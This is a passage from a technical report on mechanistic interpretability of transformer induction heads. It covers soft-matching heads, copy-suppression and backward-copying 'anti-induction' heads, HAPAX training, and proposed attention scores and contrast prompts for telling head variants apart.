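A soft-matching head also computes a mixture. If all the $\beta_r$ equal the same $\beta$, a position that matches on two tokens has the weight $(1+\gamma)^2 = 1 + 2\gamma + \gamma^2$, where $\gamma = e^\beta - 1$. The 1 counts towards the overall frequencies, each $\gamma$ towards the frequencies after a one-token match (order 1), and $\gamma^2$ towards those after a two-token match (order 2). In the example, $\gamma$ is about 6.4. The 14 positions contribute 14 to the overall frequencies. The five one-token matches, which include the full match once for each of its tokens, contribute 31.9, and the single two-token match contributes 40.8. The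 prediction is therefore 16% overall frequencies, 37% order 1 and 47% order 2. Without a full match, the last term would be zero, and the prediction would use only the overall and order 1 frequencies.

The paper contrasts this with Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, whose mixing weights it treats as fixed. They are fixed only in the simplest version. In the version that Chen and Goodman describe as standard, contexts that occur about equally often share a weight, so the weights depend on the counts. A clearer difference is that Jelinek–Mercer smoothing shortens a context by dropping its oldest token, while the head also uses positions where only the older token matches.

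For large $\beta$, the head resembles Katz back-off because it uses only the best matches available. However, Katz's method reserves some probability for successors that have never followed the full context, while the head gives them none unless it has a start marker.

Chen and Goodman compared smoothing methods on English text, with up to ten million sentences of training data. Adding a constant to the counts performed poorly, while Katz's method and a version of Jelinek–Mercer smoothing performed consistently well. This is only a weak reason to expect partial matches to be more useful than pseudo-counts in language, because an induction head is just one part of a language model, and other parts can supply the information that "the" is common.

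### What trained transformers do

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* uses chains of order 2 with five symbols and draws the transition probabilities in two ways. Under the independent prior, each of the 25 pairs gets its own random distribution, so what follows one pair doesn't help predict what follows another. Under the hierarchical prior, each single symbol first gets a distribution, and the five pairs that end in that symbol get random variations on it, so what followed E B helps predict what will follow A B.

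The group compared three kinds of two-layer model. In the first, a constructed model, the theory fixes every weight except $\beta$. The second has the same disentangled architecture but learns its weights. The third is a standard transformer with learned embeddings, an MLP and layer normalization. Each model had to predict only the last token of each sequence, and the group measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities.

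On independent chains without a start marker, the constructed model with $\beta = 100$ did as badly as raw counting on short sequences. With $\beta$ from the formula above, it came close to the Bayes estimate. The trained models also came close, and they too spread their attention over partial matches. With a start marker, even $\beta = 100$ gave nearly optimal predictions, and the trained models attended to the full matches and the marker but gave little attention to partial matches. Whether a head appears to give partial matches weight may therefore depend on whether the model had a start marker during training.

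On hierarchical chains, trained heads attended to partial matches even when they had a marker. All three kinds of model performed about equally well and clearly better than adding any fixed constant to the counts. The constructed model had only two trainable numbers here, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, so soft matching alone can explain the performance of the others. But the other methods in this comparison all ignore shorter contexts, so they are weak baselines on chains where shorter contexts help. Including Jelinek–Mercer smoothing would have been more informative. The optimal prediction has no simple formula under this prior, so it's also unclear how much room for improvement remains.

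The attention maps support the proposed mechanism. In all three kinds of model, one first-layer head copies the previous token, another copies the token two back, and the second layer does the matching. However, the group gave some of the models a head start. The trained model without a start marker began with its first-layer heads copying the right tokens, so that run shows that matching becomes soft but not that the whole circuit emerges from scratch. In the model with a marker, the group fixed the marker's vector to the neutral one.

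Under the hierarchical prior, $\beta_1$ was larger than $\beta_2$ in the disentangled models, so a match on the current token counted for more than a match on the token before it. This makes sense, because pairs that end in the same symbol have related distributions, while pairs that begin with the same symbol generally don't. The group doesn't prove that this ordering is optimal. The ordering is reversed in Ekbote and colleagues' weighted-sum circuit, where the older token has three times the weight of the current one.

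When there is no match, larger transformers can predict better than a soft-matching head, which at order 1 outputs the overall token frequencies. In the hardest setting of Feder and Urbanke's test on new tokens, a predictor that used only token counts lost 0.21 bits relative to the optimal predictor after 64 tokens. An eight-layer transformer lost only 0.01 bits, so it must have used the earlier transitions in a more sophisticated way.

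### Learning which positions to compare

Chen et al. describe a generalized induction head that compares only a chosen set of recent positions, not necessarily adjacent, and ignores all other distances. It attends evenly to the keys that match at all of the chosen positions. If no key matches at all of them, it averages all earlier tokens. The set is learned in training and then stays the same for every sequence.

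In their circuit, the first layer copies the tokens from a fixed window. A feed-forward network between the attention layers then builds features whose dot product is the product of the chosen comparisons. This product is 1 only if every comparison succeeds, whereas the sum in $s_j$ also gives weight to partial matches.

Training favors sets that are informative about the next token, but penalizes large ones because they rarely match. If there are $d$ symbols and all runs of them are equally common, the quantity that training maximizes over sets $S$ is

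$$\log I(S) - |S| \log d$$

where $I(S)$ is a measure of how much the tokens in $S$ reveal about the next one (the $\chi^2$ mutual information). Adding a position pays off only if it multiplies $I$ by more than $d$. With five symbols, two tokens must be more than five times as informative as one. A head can therefore end up with order 1 on data of order 2, simply because longer matches are too rare to be worth requiring.

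Chen et al. tested this on chains of order 2 with 100 tokens and a window of three positions. When they trained one part of the model at a time, the correct set (the last two tokens) received nearly all the weight. When they trained all the parts together, a wrong set had the most weight at first. The correct set later passed it but ended with only about 60% of the weight, while two other sets had about 20% each. Each set adds to the score of the keys that match on it, so this head also gave some weight to partial matches.

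Their convergence proof is also compatible with quite soft attention. It tracks the multiplier on the attention scores until the multiplier reaches $(\ln L)/8$ for sequences of length $L$, where a full match has $L^{1/8}$ times the weight of a non-match. That factor is 1.8 for 100 tokens and only 5.6 for a million.

A head can also match softly by treating different tokens as similar. This wouldn't help with the Markov chains above, because swapping the names of two symbols doesn't change the task. In language, though, "comes" and "coming" often lead to similar continuations. *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor that uses this kind of similarity. The predictor is a separate program inspired by induction heads, not a head found in a language model. It scores two passages as similar if they lead to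 similar predictions for the next word, and uses the score as a fractional count.

With GPT-2's tokens and the same 1,024-token context, this fuzzy matching made more correct predictions than exact matching. The share of correct predictions rose from 36.7% to 41.1% on one set of texts, from 17.2% to 25.2% on another and from 37.0% to 38.7% on a third. Fuzzy matching helped most when the longest exact match was under three tokens. Contexts that are similar but not identical therefore contain useful information, which a language model could also learn to use.

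### A profile of weights instead of one order

A soft-matching head has no single order. It has a weight for each distance, $\beta_1, \beta_2, \beta_3$ and so on, and an ordinary induction head is the special case where only $\beta_1$ is above zero. The following heads all give a two-token match 54.6 times the weight of a non-match, but they treat partial matches very differently:

| Head | Only the older token matches | Only the current token matches | Both match |
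|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 ($\beta_1=4$, $\beta_2=0$) | 1 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Equal weights ($\beta_1=\beta_2=2$) | 7.4 | 7.4 | 54.6 |
| Current token favored ($\beta_1=3$, $\beta_2=1$) | 2.7 | 20.1 | 54.6 |
| Both tokens or nothing | 1 | 1 | 54.6 |

On a random sequence of 50 tokens repeated twice, nearly every query has one full match and no partial ones. Without a start marker, all four heads would have a standard induction score of 0.42 or 0.43. With 1,000 tokens, the same heads would score about 0.04, because the many non-matches together receive most of the attention. A soft-matching head's score therefore depends heavily on the length of the test, and a long test could miss the head.

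To measure the profile, one can compare two keys, $j$ and $j'$, for the same query. If both match at the same distances, except that only $j$ matches at distance $r$, then

$$\ln \frac{A_{t,j}}{A_{t,j'}} = \beta_r$$

because the softmax divides both weights by the same total. This gives a slope for each distance. In the 16-token example, the full match gets 0.63 and each half match 0.085, and the logarithm of their ratio is 2.

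The lifts for Mistral-7B can't provide these slopes, because the lifts count only unbroken runs of matching tokens. A key where only the older token matches is grouped with keys that have no match.

One slope per distance is enough only if the matches add up as they do in $s_j$. For the head in the last row of the table, the slope at distance 2 is 4 when the current token matches and 0 when it doesn't, so one has to measure it in both cases.

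Kissane and colleagues' experiment on real text gives a rough value for one of the two cases in GPT-2 small. When they removed the match on the older token, head 5.1's average attention to its target fell from 0.55 to 0.05. The odds fell by a factor of about 23, which corresponds to a slope of about 3.1 at distance 2 when the current token matches.

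## The two kinds of anti-induction head

Researchers use the name "anti-induction head" for two kinds of head that have little in common. In the sequence X A B … A, a suppressing induction head attends to B, like an ordinary induction head, but lowers B's logit. A backward-copying head attends to the earlier A and raises the logit of X, the token before it.

| Head | Attends to | Effect | Standard induction score | Duplicate-token attention |
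|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary induction | B | Raises B | High | Low |
| Suppressing | B | Lowers B | High | Low |
| Backward-copying | Earlier A | Raises X | Low | High |
| Duplicate-token | Earlier A | Varies | Low | High |

Both meanings are in current use. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for suppression. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) uses it for backward copying and defines suppression separately.

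### Heads that match but don't copy

Olsson and colleagues first reported the suppressing kind. In their models with more than 16 layers, they noticed a few heads with good prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among the things they couldn't explain.

The copying score discards every logit that a head lowers, so it shows that these heads aren't ordinary induction heads but not that they make the attended token less likely.

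### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, provide direct evidence of suppression and a mechanism for it. They studied L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10) in GPT-2 small, which mainly stops the model from repeating words. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
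3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

The head attends to different tokens depending on what the model is about to predict. In this example, "and" has not occurred before, so there is no induction target.

The group looked at the 5% of predictions where L10H7 had the largest effect, which account for half of the head's reduction in loss. In a sample of these, 80% fitted all three steps, meaning that a token from the text was among the model's ten most confident predictions before the head acted, the head gave that token its highest or second-highest attention, and the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

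The weights show the same behavior. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that L10H7 lowers most when it attends to that token. The exceptions are often function words such as "of" and "the". To test the QK circuit, the group used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a confident prediction of that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key was that of the same token. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token instead, so L10H7 doesn't simply attend to earlier copies of the current token. L3H0, a duplicate-token head in the same model, shows the opposite pattern.

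To estimate how much of the head's behavior this explains, the group removed everything else the head does. For each query, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of that output that lowered those tokens' logits. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

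That figure is less decisive than it seems, because parts of the same procedure preserve over half of the effect of many other late heads. The procedure also takes the head's actual attention weights as given. Recomputing the weights from the predicted tokens alone recovered only 25% of the effect, or 61% after adding semantically similar tokens and adjusting the attention for each token. It is therefore clearer what L10H7 does with a token than why it attends to that token.

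### From names to random tokens

Earlier work had found heads like this on a narrower task, completing sentences such as "John and Mary went shopping, and Mary gave some milk to", where the answer is the indirect object, "John". In GPT-2 small, heads in layer 9 called name movers copy "John" into the prediction, and L10H7 and L11H10 then suppress it, though not by enough to change the model's answer. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, later heads compensated, and 39% of that compensation came from these two heads having less to suppress.

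The same mechanism should produce anti-induction on a repeated random sequence. At the second A in A B … A, induction heads in earlier layers, such as L5H1 and L5H5, predict B. L10H7 then attends to the earlier B and lowers B's logit. Because B is the induction target, attending to it raises L10H7's standard induction score, even though only the earlier heads compare the current token with the one before B. If those heads need two matching tokens, L10H7 will appear to need two as well.

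The group tested whether heads that suppress names also suppress repeated random tokens by scoring heads on both tasks in models with several architectures. The score for random tokens is a copying score with its sign reversed, so a head gets a positive score for working against the repetition. The appendix that reports the comparison doesn't include a formula, but the score must use the head's output, since attention weights can't be negative. It is probably the amount by which the head directly lowers the logit of the repetition's next token.

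L10H7 ranked first among GPT-2 small's heads on both tasks. Across models, the two scores correlated strongly among heads where both were positive, though the appendix gives no coefficient. This comparison leaves out heads that suppress on only one task, so it doesn't show how often a head that suppresses repeated random tokens is a general copy suppressor.

### Is anti-induction a separate function?

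For L10H7, anti-induction is very likely just one effect of copy suppression. The head also suppresses copying in ordinary text, where the prediction often has nothing to do with induction, and its weights fit the copy-suppression mechanism for most of the vocabulary.

But a head with a different circuit could produce the same scores as a copy suppressor on the standard prompt. It could find the induction target by itself, using a previous-token head as an ordinary induction head does, and have an OV circuit that lowers the attended token's logit.

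Two tests should distinguish the two kinds of head. Removing the induction heads in earlier layers should greatly reduce a copy suppressor's attention to the target, but not the attention of a head that does its own matching. In a sequence such as B Y A B … A, a copy suppressor should attend to both Bs, because both match the predicted token, whereas a head that does its own matching should attend only to the B after A. McDougall and colleagues don't report either test on random tokens.

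There is less evidence from other models. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that stood out in the QK test were among the three that most strongly suppressed the right name on the indirect-object task. The group also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. No one has shown which mechanism the heads in Olsson and colleagues' large models use.

It is also unclear why such heads form. They may stop the model from becoming overconfident. Most heads make GPT-2 small's predictions more confident, but L10H7 makes them less confident and reduces the model's overconfidence. Alternatively, the heads may correct earlier layers that copy too readily. In models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the heads may counteract a built-in tendency to predict the current token again. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Pythia models also have such heads but use separate matrices.

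### Training without a reward for induction

If suppressing heads form to correct excessive copying, a model with little reason to copy might have fewer of them. Şahin and colleagues trained such a model, but to find out whether other forms of in-context learning depend on induction heads.

Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the training loss if the token and the one before it have already occurred together in the same context. The excluded positions are

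$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j)\ \text{for some } i < j\,\}$$

If "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice, the second "Dursley" doesn't count towards the loss. The second "Mrs" still counts, because an induction head couldn't have predicted it, unless the same word came before "Mrs" both times.

The group trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens. The HAPAX model's loss excluded 31.7% of these tokens. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads exceeded 80% on the standard induction score at some point in training, and most of the strong heads emerged suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one head exceeded 80%, and it took about 1,800 training steps to develop.

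The HAPAX model also became much worse at continuing a repeated random sequence. After 5,000 steps, it predicted the right token 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. Having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't by itself explain the gap, because a model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens excluded was right 93.5% of the time.

The HAPAX model could still learn from examples in the prompt on tasks whose answers need not appear there, such as naming a country's capital. Over 34 such tasks, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the examples never included the right answer, the HAPAX model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. This makes sense because copying an answer from those examples is always a mistake.

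### Why the HAPAX model has more suppressing heads

The group then took the ten heads with the highest standard scores in each model and tested whether they helped predict the next token in a repeated random sequence. They replaced a head's output at the last position with its average over 10,000 samples of training text and measured the change in the probability of the correct token. Replacing the output at every position could also have disrupted the previous-token heads that induction depends on.

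Six of the ten heads in the HAPAX model made the right token less likely, compared with two of the ten in the ordinary model. So a fifth of the ordinary model's heads with the highest standard scores had the opposite effect from an induction head. These counts come from one training run of each kind. The measurement includes a head's effects through later layers, so a head might lower the token's probability indirectly.

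HAPAX removes the reward for induction and also gives the model an incentive to suppress it. At every position that still counts towards the loss, the correct token has never followed the current token earlier in the context. Every token that induction would suggest is therefore wrong, and the model can reduce its loss by making those tokens less likely. This incentive could explain the increase from two to six, where one would expect a decrease if suppression were a response to copying. Random exclusion doesn't create this incentive, which may explain why it left copying almost intact.

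This kind of training should therefore produce suppressing heads. It remains unclear how they work. They might find the target by their own matching or respond to the copying that remains in the model, as L10H7 does. The result is evidence that training can produce many suppressing heads when repetition is penalized, but it doesn't show whether anti-induction is a separate function.

Some heads still attend to induction targets even when the loss never rewards copying, which is also puzzling. Şahin and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads form for other reasons, such as joining word fragments, and that later heads then pick up the information they supply. To test this, they took the output of layer 4 from the ordinary model after 5,000 training steps, when that layer had previous-token heads, and inserted it into the same model with its initial random weights. The highest standard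 score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

The increase is small, and 0.122 is low for an induction head. But the three heads with the highest scores in this test were also among the top five in the fully trained ordinary model. Two of the top three heads in the trained HAPAX model, which started from the same random weights, also had higher scores after the insertion. Some heads may therefore start with a slight tendency to attend to induction targets, which training then strengthens. Layer 4's output contains more than previous-token information, which is one weakness of the test. Inserting the output of an earlier layer without strong previous-token heads would have been a useful comparison.

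### Copying backwards

The other meaning of "anti-induction" comes from *Born a Transformer* by Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025). They reasoned that a transformer that can find the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token should also be able to find the token before it, using nearly the same parts.

In the sequence X A B … A, a previous-token head stores a copy of X at the first A and a copy of A at B. An ordinary induction head matches the second A with the copy of A stored at B. A backward-copying head matches the second A directly with the first A, then retrieves the X stored there. Both heads use previous-token information, the induction head to decide where to attend and the backward-copying head as the content to copy.

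A backward-copying head would be useful for reversing a string. Suppose a model has to turn *s y b* into *b y s* and has just written *y*. The head attends to the *y* in the original string and retrieves *s*, the next letter of the answer.

Veitsman and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. The models had to give the character to the right or left of a given one, or copy a string forwards or in reverse. The researchers had predicted from theory that direction would make no difference, but the models were consistently better at retrieving to the right and copying forwards. Instruction-tuned versions showed the same gap. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each task largely removed it, so the architecture isn't the obstacle. Ordinary text probably requires a model to continue a passage far more often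 than to reverse one.

The group also measured attention from each token in the copy to the same token in the original and to the token after it. Fine-tuning on reversal increased the attention to the same token, and fine-tuning on forward copying increased the attention to the next one.

### The same-token score

Sabry and Belz turned this measurement into a score for individual heads. Their prompt consists of 500 random tokens, a separator and the same 500 tokens again. For a sequence of $s$ tokens, the score is

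$$\text{same-token score} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} A_{s+1+i,\;i}$$

averaged over 50,000 prompts. Position $s+1+i$ holds the second copy of the token at position $i$, and the extra 1 is for the separator. On a plot of the attention pattern, these weights lie on a diagonal line, next to the line for the standard induction score.

However, this score measures duplicate-token attention. Without the separator, it is the score that *How Perturbations Propagate* uses for duplicate-token heads. In *lamp river seven cold under lamp river*, a backward-copying head at the second *river* attends to the first one and makes *lamp* more likely. A duplicate-token head attends to the same place and so gets the same score, even though it may only pass on the information that *river* has occurred before.

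This can be misleading in a one-layer model. In the first layer, the vector at each position contains no information about the previous token, so a head there can't copy backwards, but it can match identical tokens. If it uses only the tokens, it splits its attention between the earlier occurrence and the current position, which also matches, and scores up to 0.5. If it also uses position to avoid attending to the current token, it can score close to 1.

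This confusion is likely in language models too. GPT-2 small's L3H0 matches identical tokens, and Mistral-7B's L15H21 attends mainly to earlier occurrences of the current token. Both heads could score well without copying anything backwards.

A low score is more informative, though only about this kind of prompt. In Sabry and Belz's models, the score never exceeded about 0.04, even when they mixed reversed strings into the training data. But their test repeats the sequence forwards, so copying backwards would always give the wrong next token. The test could therefore miss a head that copies backwards only when the prompt requires it. Veitsman and colleagues, by contrast, gave their pretrained models ten examples of the task before measuring attention.

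Veitsman and colleagues also ran a test that does separate backward copying from duplicate-token attention. They first ran the model with attention from each position to the previous one blocked in the original string, and saved the resulting values. They then ran it normally, but whenever a token in the answer attended to the same token in the original, they substituted the saved value. The heads could still attend to the right place, but could no longer retrieve the preceding token from it. This left forward copying intact but severely damaged reversal, with accuracy falling to zero in the fine-tuned models. Because they changed all heads at once, the result shows that the models copy backwards in this way, but it doesn't identify which heads do it.

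## Scores that tell the variants apart

A few short prompts are enough to distinguish these heads if we correct for effects unrelated to induction and measure each head's output as well as its attention. Some of the measurements below come from published work. We derived the others from the ideal heads described above, so they are predictions, not results from trained models.

### A target score for any order

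The standard induction score checks one key for each query. A more general score starts by marking every induction target in a sequence. Let $M^{(k)}_{t,j}$ equal 1 if position $j$ is an induction target of order $k$ for the query at $t$, and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of the head's attention that falls on marked positions:

$$S_k = \frac{\sum_{t}\sum_{j} A_{t,j}\,M^{(k)}_{t,j}}{\sum_{t}\sum_{j} A_{t,j}}$$

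*Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) gives the score for $k = 1$. This report derives the extension to higher orders, which changes only the matrix. The `transformer_lens.head_detector` module in the interpretability library TransformerLens does the same calculation with any matrix the user supplies, so it can already compute the score at every order.

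In the sequence 2 1 2 3 2 1 2 1 3 2 from the Markov chain example, the final 2 has four targets of order 1, at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8. Only position 6 is also a target of order 2, because it follows 3 2. At this query, a statistical induction head of order 1 has $S_1 = 1$ and $S_2 = 0.25$, while a head of order 2 scores 1 on both.

The score depends on which queries are included in the sum. Mistry and colleagues divide by all the attention in the pattern, including attention from queries with no target. Their prompts were 500 different tokens repeated once, so half the queries have no target and a perfect head would score 0.5. Before training, the heads that they counted as induction heads in GPT-2 small averaged 0.0007, the same as uniform attention ($\ln 2/1000 \approx 0.0007$). After training on ten billion tokens of web text, the average was 0.05, about a tenth of the 0.5 maximum. Summing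 only over queries with at least one target makes the maximum 1.

### Distance

Words tend to recur close together, so a head that prefers nearby tokens can give induction targets a fair amount of attention. Oskin's lift corrects for this by comparing positions at the same distance. When he left out all keys fewer than 65 tokens back, no lift changed by more than about one point, which hardly matters for a lift of 176 but could matter a lot for a lift of 2.

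The lift doesn't work on the standard prompt. With 50 random tokens repeated twice, the target is always 49 positions back, so nearly all of a head's attention at that distance is on targets. A perfect induction head would therefore have a lift of about 1, which normally means no preference. The standard score has the opposite problem, because a head that ignored the tokens and always attended 49 positions back would score 1.

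A simple remedy for both problems, derived here, is to put a different number of random filler tokens between the two copies in each prompt. The distance to the target then varies, and the positional head attends to the target only when the gap puts it at the head's fixed distance. One can then also compute the lift over the whole set of prompts, because most keys at any given distance are no longer targets.

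Mistry and colleagues corrected for distance by plotting a head's attention against position relative to the earlier occurrence. They fitted a straight line to the parts of the curve more than 50 positions away and subtracted it. This worked for their models trained on Wikipedia articles, but the curves of their models trained on web text were often too irregular for a straight line to fit.

### The first token

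Many heads leave most of their attention on the first token when they find nothing to attend to. One can leave that token out and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one:

$$A'_{t,j} = \frac{A_{t,j}}{1 - A_{t,1}} \qquad (j > 1)$$

TransformerLens has an option to omit the first token, while Oskin omits the first 64 positions of each window, all newlines, and any position that takes over 5% of the window's attention. He has some evidence that attention to these positions works as an off switch for the head. In the layers he tested, moving a head's attention from these positions and spreading it evenly over the last 64 tokens harmed predictions more than removing the head.

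The correction can make an idle head look important. A head with 99% of its attention on the first token and 0.8% on induction targets scores 0.008 without the correction and 0.8 with it, so it makes sense to report both. Oskin's "rate of abstention", the share of queries where a head puts at least 90% of its attention on the default positions, also helps to identify such heads. In Mistral-7B, the median head had a rate of 3.8%, but a quarter of the heads had rates of 22.6% or more.

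Leaving out the first token can also discard information. The start marker can supply pseudo-counts, as in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. With five symbols and one pseudo-count for each, an ideal head puts 1/6 of its attention on its targets after one match and 2/3 after ten. The corrected score is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the number of matches.

### Chance matches

In a random sequence of $V$ equally likely symbols, a given position matches the last $k$ tokens by chance with probability $1/V^k$. With three symbols, that is 33% at order 1, 11% at order 2 and 4% at order 3. The following correction, derived here, gives 0 to a head that attends evenly to everything and leaves a perfect score at 1:

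$$S_k^{*} = \frac{S_k - p_k}{1 - p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of available positions that are targets. In random sequences it's about $1/V^k$, but in ordinary text one has to count the targets, because some tokens are much more common than others. With GPT-2's vocabulary, $1/V$ is about 0.00002, but a single token that makes up 5% of a text alone produces chance matches at a rate of 0.0025, more than a hundred times as high.

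The correction also stops duplicate-token attention from raising the score in small alphabets. With three symbols, a head that attends only to earlier occurrences of the current symbol has $S_1 \approx 1/3$ and a corrected score of about 0.

Aoyama and colleagues published a different correction, for models trained with contexts of only 4, 8 or 16 tokens. They simulated random attention patterns and found that a head needs a standard score of 0.72, 0.35 or 0.16, respectively, to be above chance at the 1% level. They concluded from this that such short contexts don't produce induction heads. The 1% level applies to one head, but each of these models has 16. If the heads were independent, at least one of 16 random heads would pass about 15% of the time. This would matter to anyone using the thresholds to show that a head exists, but it doesn't weaken the paper's negative result.

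Neither correction establishes a head's order, because every order-2 target is also an order-1 target. With ten symbols, 1% of positions are order-2 targets. An order-1 head that attends only to order-1 targets puts about 10% of its attention on these positions, ten times the chance level, without using the older token. The ratio $S_2/S_1$ avoids this problem. For an order-1 statistical head, it equals the share of order-1 targets that are also order-2 targets, which is about $1/V$. For an order-2 head, it is 1 wherever there is a full match.

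### Two phrases that end in the same token

A more direct test of order makes two targets compete for the same query. The prompt contains the phrases A X B and C X D, separated by random filler, and ends in A X:

$$\text{A X B} \;\dots\; \text{C X D} \;\dots\; \text{A X}$$

Both B and D follow an X, but only B follows A X. If $a_B$ and $a_D$ are the head's attention on B and D at the final X, the contrast is

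$$c = \frac{a_B - a_D}{a_B + a_D}$$

An order-2 head attends only to B and has a contrast of 1. An order-1 statistical head attends equally to B and D and has a contrast of 0. An order-1 head that attends only to the latest target, D, has a contrast of -1. Swapping the first two phrases changes this head's contrast to 1, the same as an order-2 head's, so distinguishing the two requires both versions of the prompt.

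For a soft-matching head, B matches on both tokens and D only on the current one. The two attention weights are proportional to $e^{\beta_1+\beta_2}$ and $e^{\beta_1}$, so

$$c = \frac{e^{\beta_2} - 1}{e^{\beta_2} + 1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta_2}{2}\right)$$

The contrast depends only on the weight of the older token. If both weights equal 0.8, it is 0.38.

| Ideal head | C X D second | A X B second |
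|---|---|---|
| Order 1, attends to all targets | 0 | 0 |
| Order 1, latest target only | -1 | 1 |
| Order 1, first target only | 1 | -1 |
| Order 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft matching, $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.8$ | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Soft matching, $\beta_1=\beta_2=2$ | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Soft matching, $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.8$, prefers later targets | -0.10 | 0.72 |

In the last row, the later target gets a bonus of 1 in the attention score before the softmax. The average of the two contrasts is 0.31, compared with 0.38 for the same head without the bonus. It's better to average the logarithms of $a_B/a_D$, which are -0.2 and 1.8. Their mean is 0.8, the weight of the older token, and half their difference is 1, the bonus for the later target. The two prompts are therefore enough to measure both properties, as long as the effect of position is simply added to the attention score.

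The contrast needs no correction for attention to the first token, which reduces $a_B$ and $a_D$ by the same factor. Both weights also belong to the same query, so the frequency of the current token can't produce a difference, whereas it can with the lifts for Mistral-7B. But the contrast means little if both weights are tiny, so one should report their sum too.

This test separates the four heads that have different matching rules but standard scores of 0.42 or 0.43. Their contrasts would be 0 for the order-1 head, 0.76 for the head with equal weights, 0.46 for the head that favors the current token, and 0.96 for the head that requires both tokens. For head 5.1 in GPT-2 small, the weight of about 3.1 estimated above for the older token corresponds to a contrast of 0.91.

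### The prompt on a two-layer model

In the blog post *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, Farrell ran this prompt on a two-layer attention-only model. At the end of A X B … C X D … A X, the model gave B an average probability of 6.5% and D 1.3%, so it used the token before X. Swapping the first two phrases gave a similar result, with a slightly higher probability for B.

The experiment also tested longer phrases, in which the two contexts end in the same two, three or four tokens and differ only in the token before those. A phrase of $n$ tokens requires a match of order $n-1$. (The post's example for length 5 has one token too many, but the lengths in its table are right, because its results for length 3 match those for A X B.) The last column below applies the contrast formula to the average probabilities instead of to attention.

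| Phrase length | Order needed | P(B) | P(D) | Mean logit difference | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.049 | -0.14 | -0.02 |

The steady decline looks like soft matching, with less weight on older tokens. A model with a single order-2 head would show a sharp drop after length 3. A slight bias toward later positions would explain the small preference for D at length 6, where the match no longer helps.

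These figures describe the model's predictions rather than any single head's attention. To find the heads responsible, Farrell replaced the final A with C and tested which heads could restore the original prediction. One second-layer head, L1H6, mattered at every length. At length 3, two first-layer heads also mattered. One attends to the previous token, and the other to the last four or five tokens, most strongly to the one two back. At lengths 4 and 5, the head that attends to several tokens became the most important in the first layer.

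### Heads that only seem to match in order

The first-layer head that averages over several tokens might not record their order. Farrell tested this with a prompt whose last three tokens had appeared together earlier in a different order. The model still preferred the token that had followed them, by 5.61 logits over a rival that had also followed the current token. The post doesn't treat this result as conclusive, but a head that matches recent tokens regardless of their order would get a contrast near 1 on the basic prompt.

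A control derived here could detect such a head. The prompt ends in A Y X instead of A X, so that Y separates the matching tokens. For a true order-2 head, B and D now match equally well, since each follows an X and neither follows Y X, so the contrast falls to 0. A head that only checks whether A occurred recently still favors B.

In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) ran a related test by scrambling the words in the third copy of the repeated phrase from *Richard III*. Each word there still has a successor, so an order-1 head that attends to all targets should give that copy as much attention as the others. Two of the heads they studied in Qwen2.5-1.5B almost stopped attending to the scrambled copy. These heads are therefore sensitive to more than the current token, but the test doesn't show how many tokens they match, because scrambling changes the whole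 context at once.

Heads that match by meaning cause a different problem. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that match words with their translations or antonyms, or match one kinship term with another. One head matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and predicts another line break. It copies the attended token as an ordinary induction head does, and differs only in how it matches.

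A target score that compares tokens will miss this head on a poem. But on a repeated random sequence, such a head could score close to 1, since every token resembles itself. *Some common confusion about induction heads* similarly points out that some heads may do complicated things with ordinary text and fall back on induction when random tokens leave nothing else to use. One should therefore compute $S_k$ on both kinds of text. A high score on random tokens and a low one on ordinary text would suggest that the head has other functions.

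Similar words can also distort the contrast. If A is "aunt" and C is "uncle", a head that treats them as equivalent will attend to B and D equally and look like a head of order 1, even if it uses two tokens. Choosing unrelated tokens for A and C avoids this. The problem is harder to avoid in novels, where Oskin found that heads select among occurrences partly by content. When the occurrence the heads attended to led to the right prediction and the longest-match rule didn't, that occurrence was the latest one only 35% to 40% of the time. So a simple preference for recent tokens can't explain most of these cases either.

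### Unequal counts

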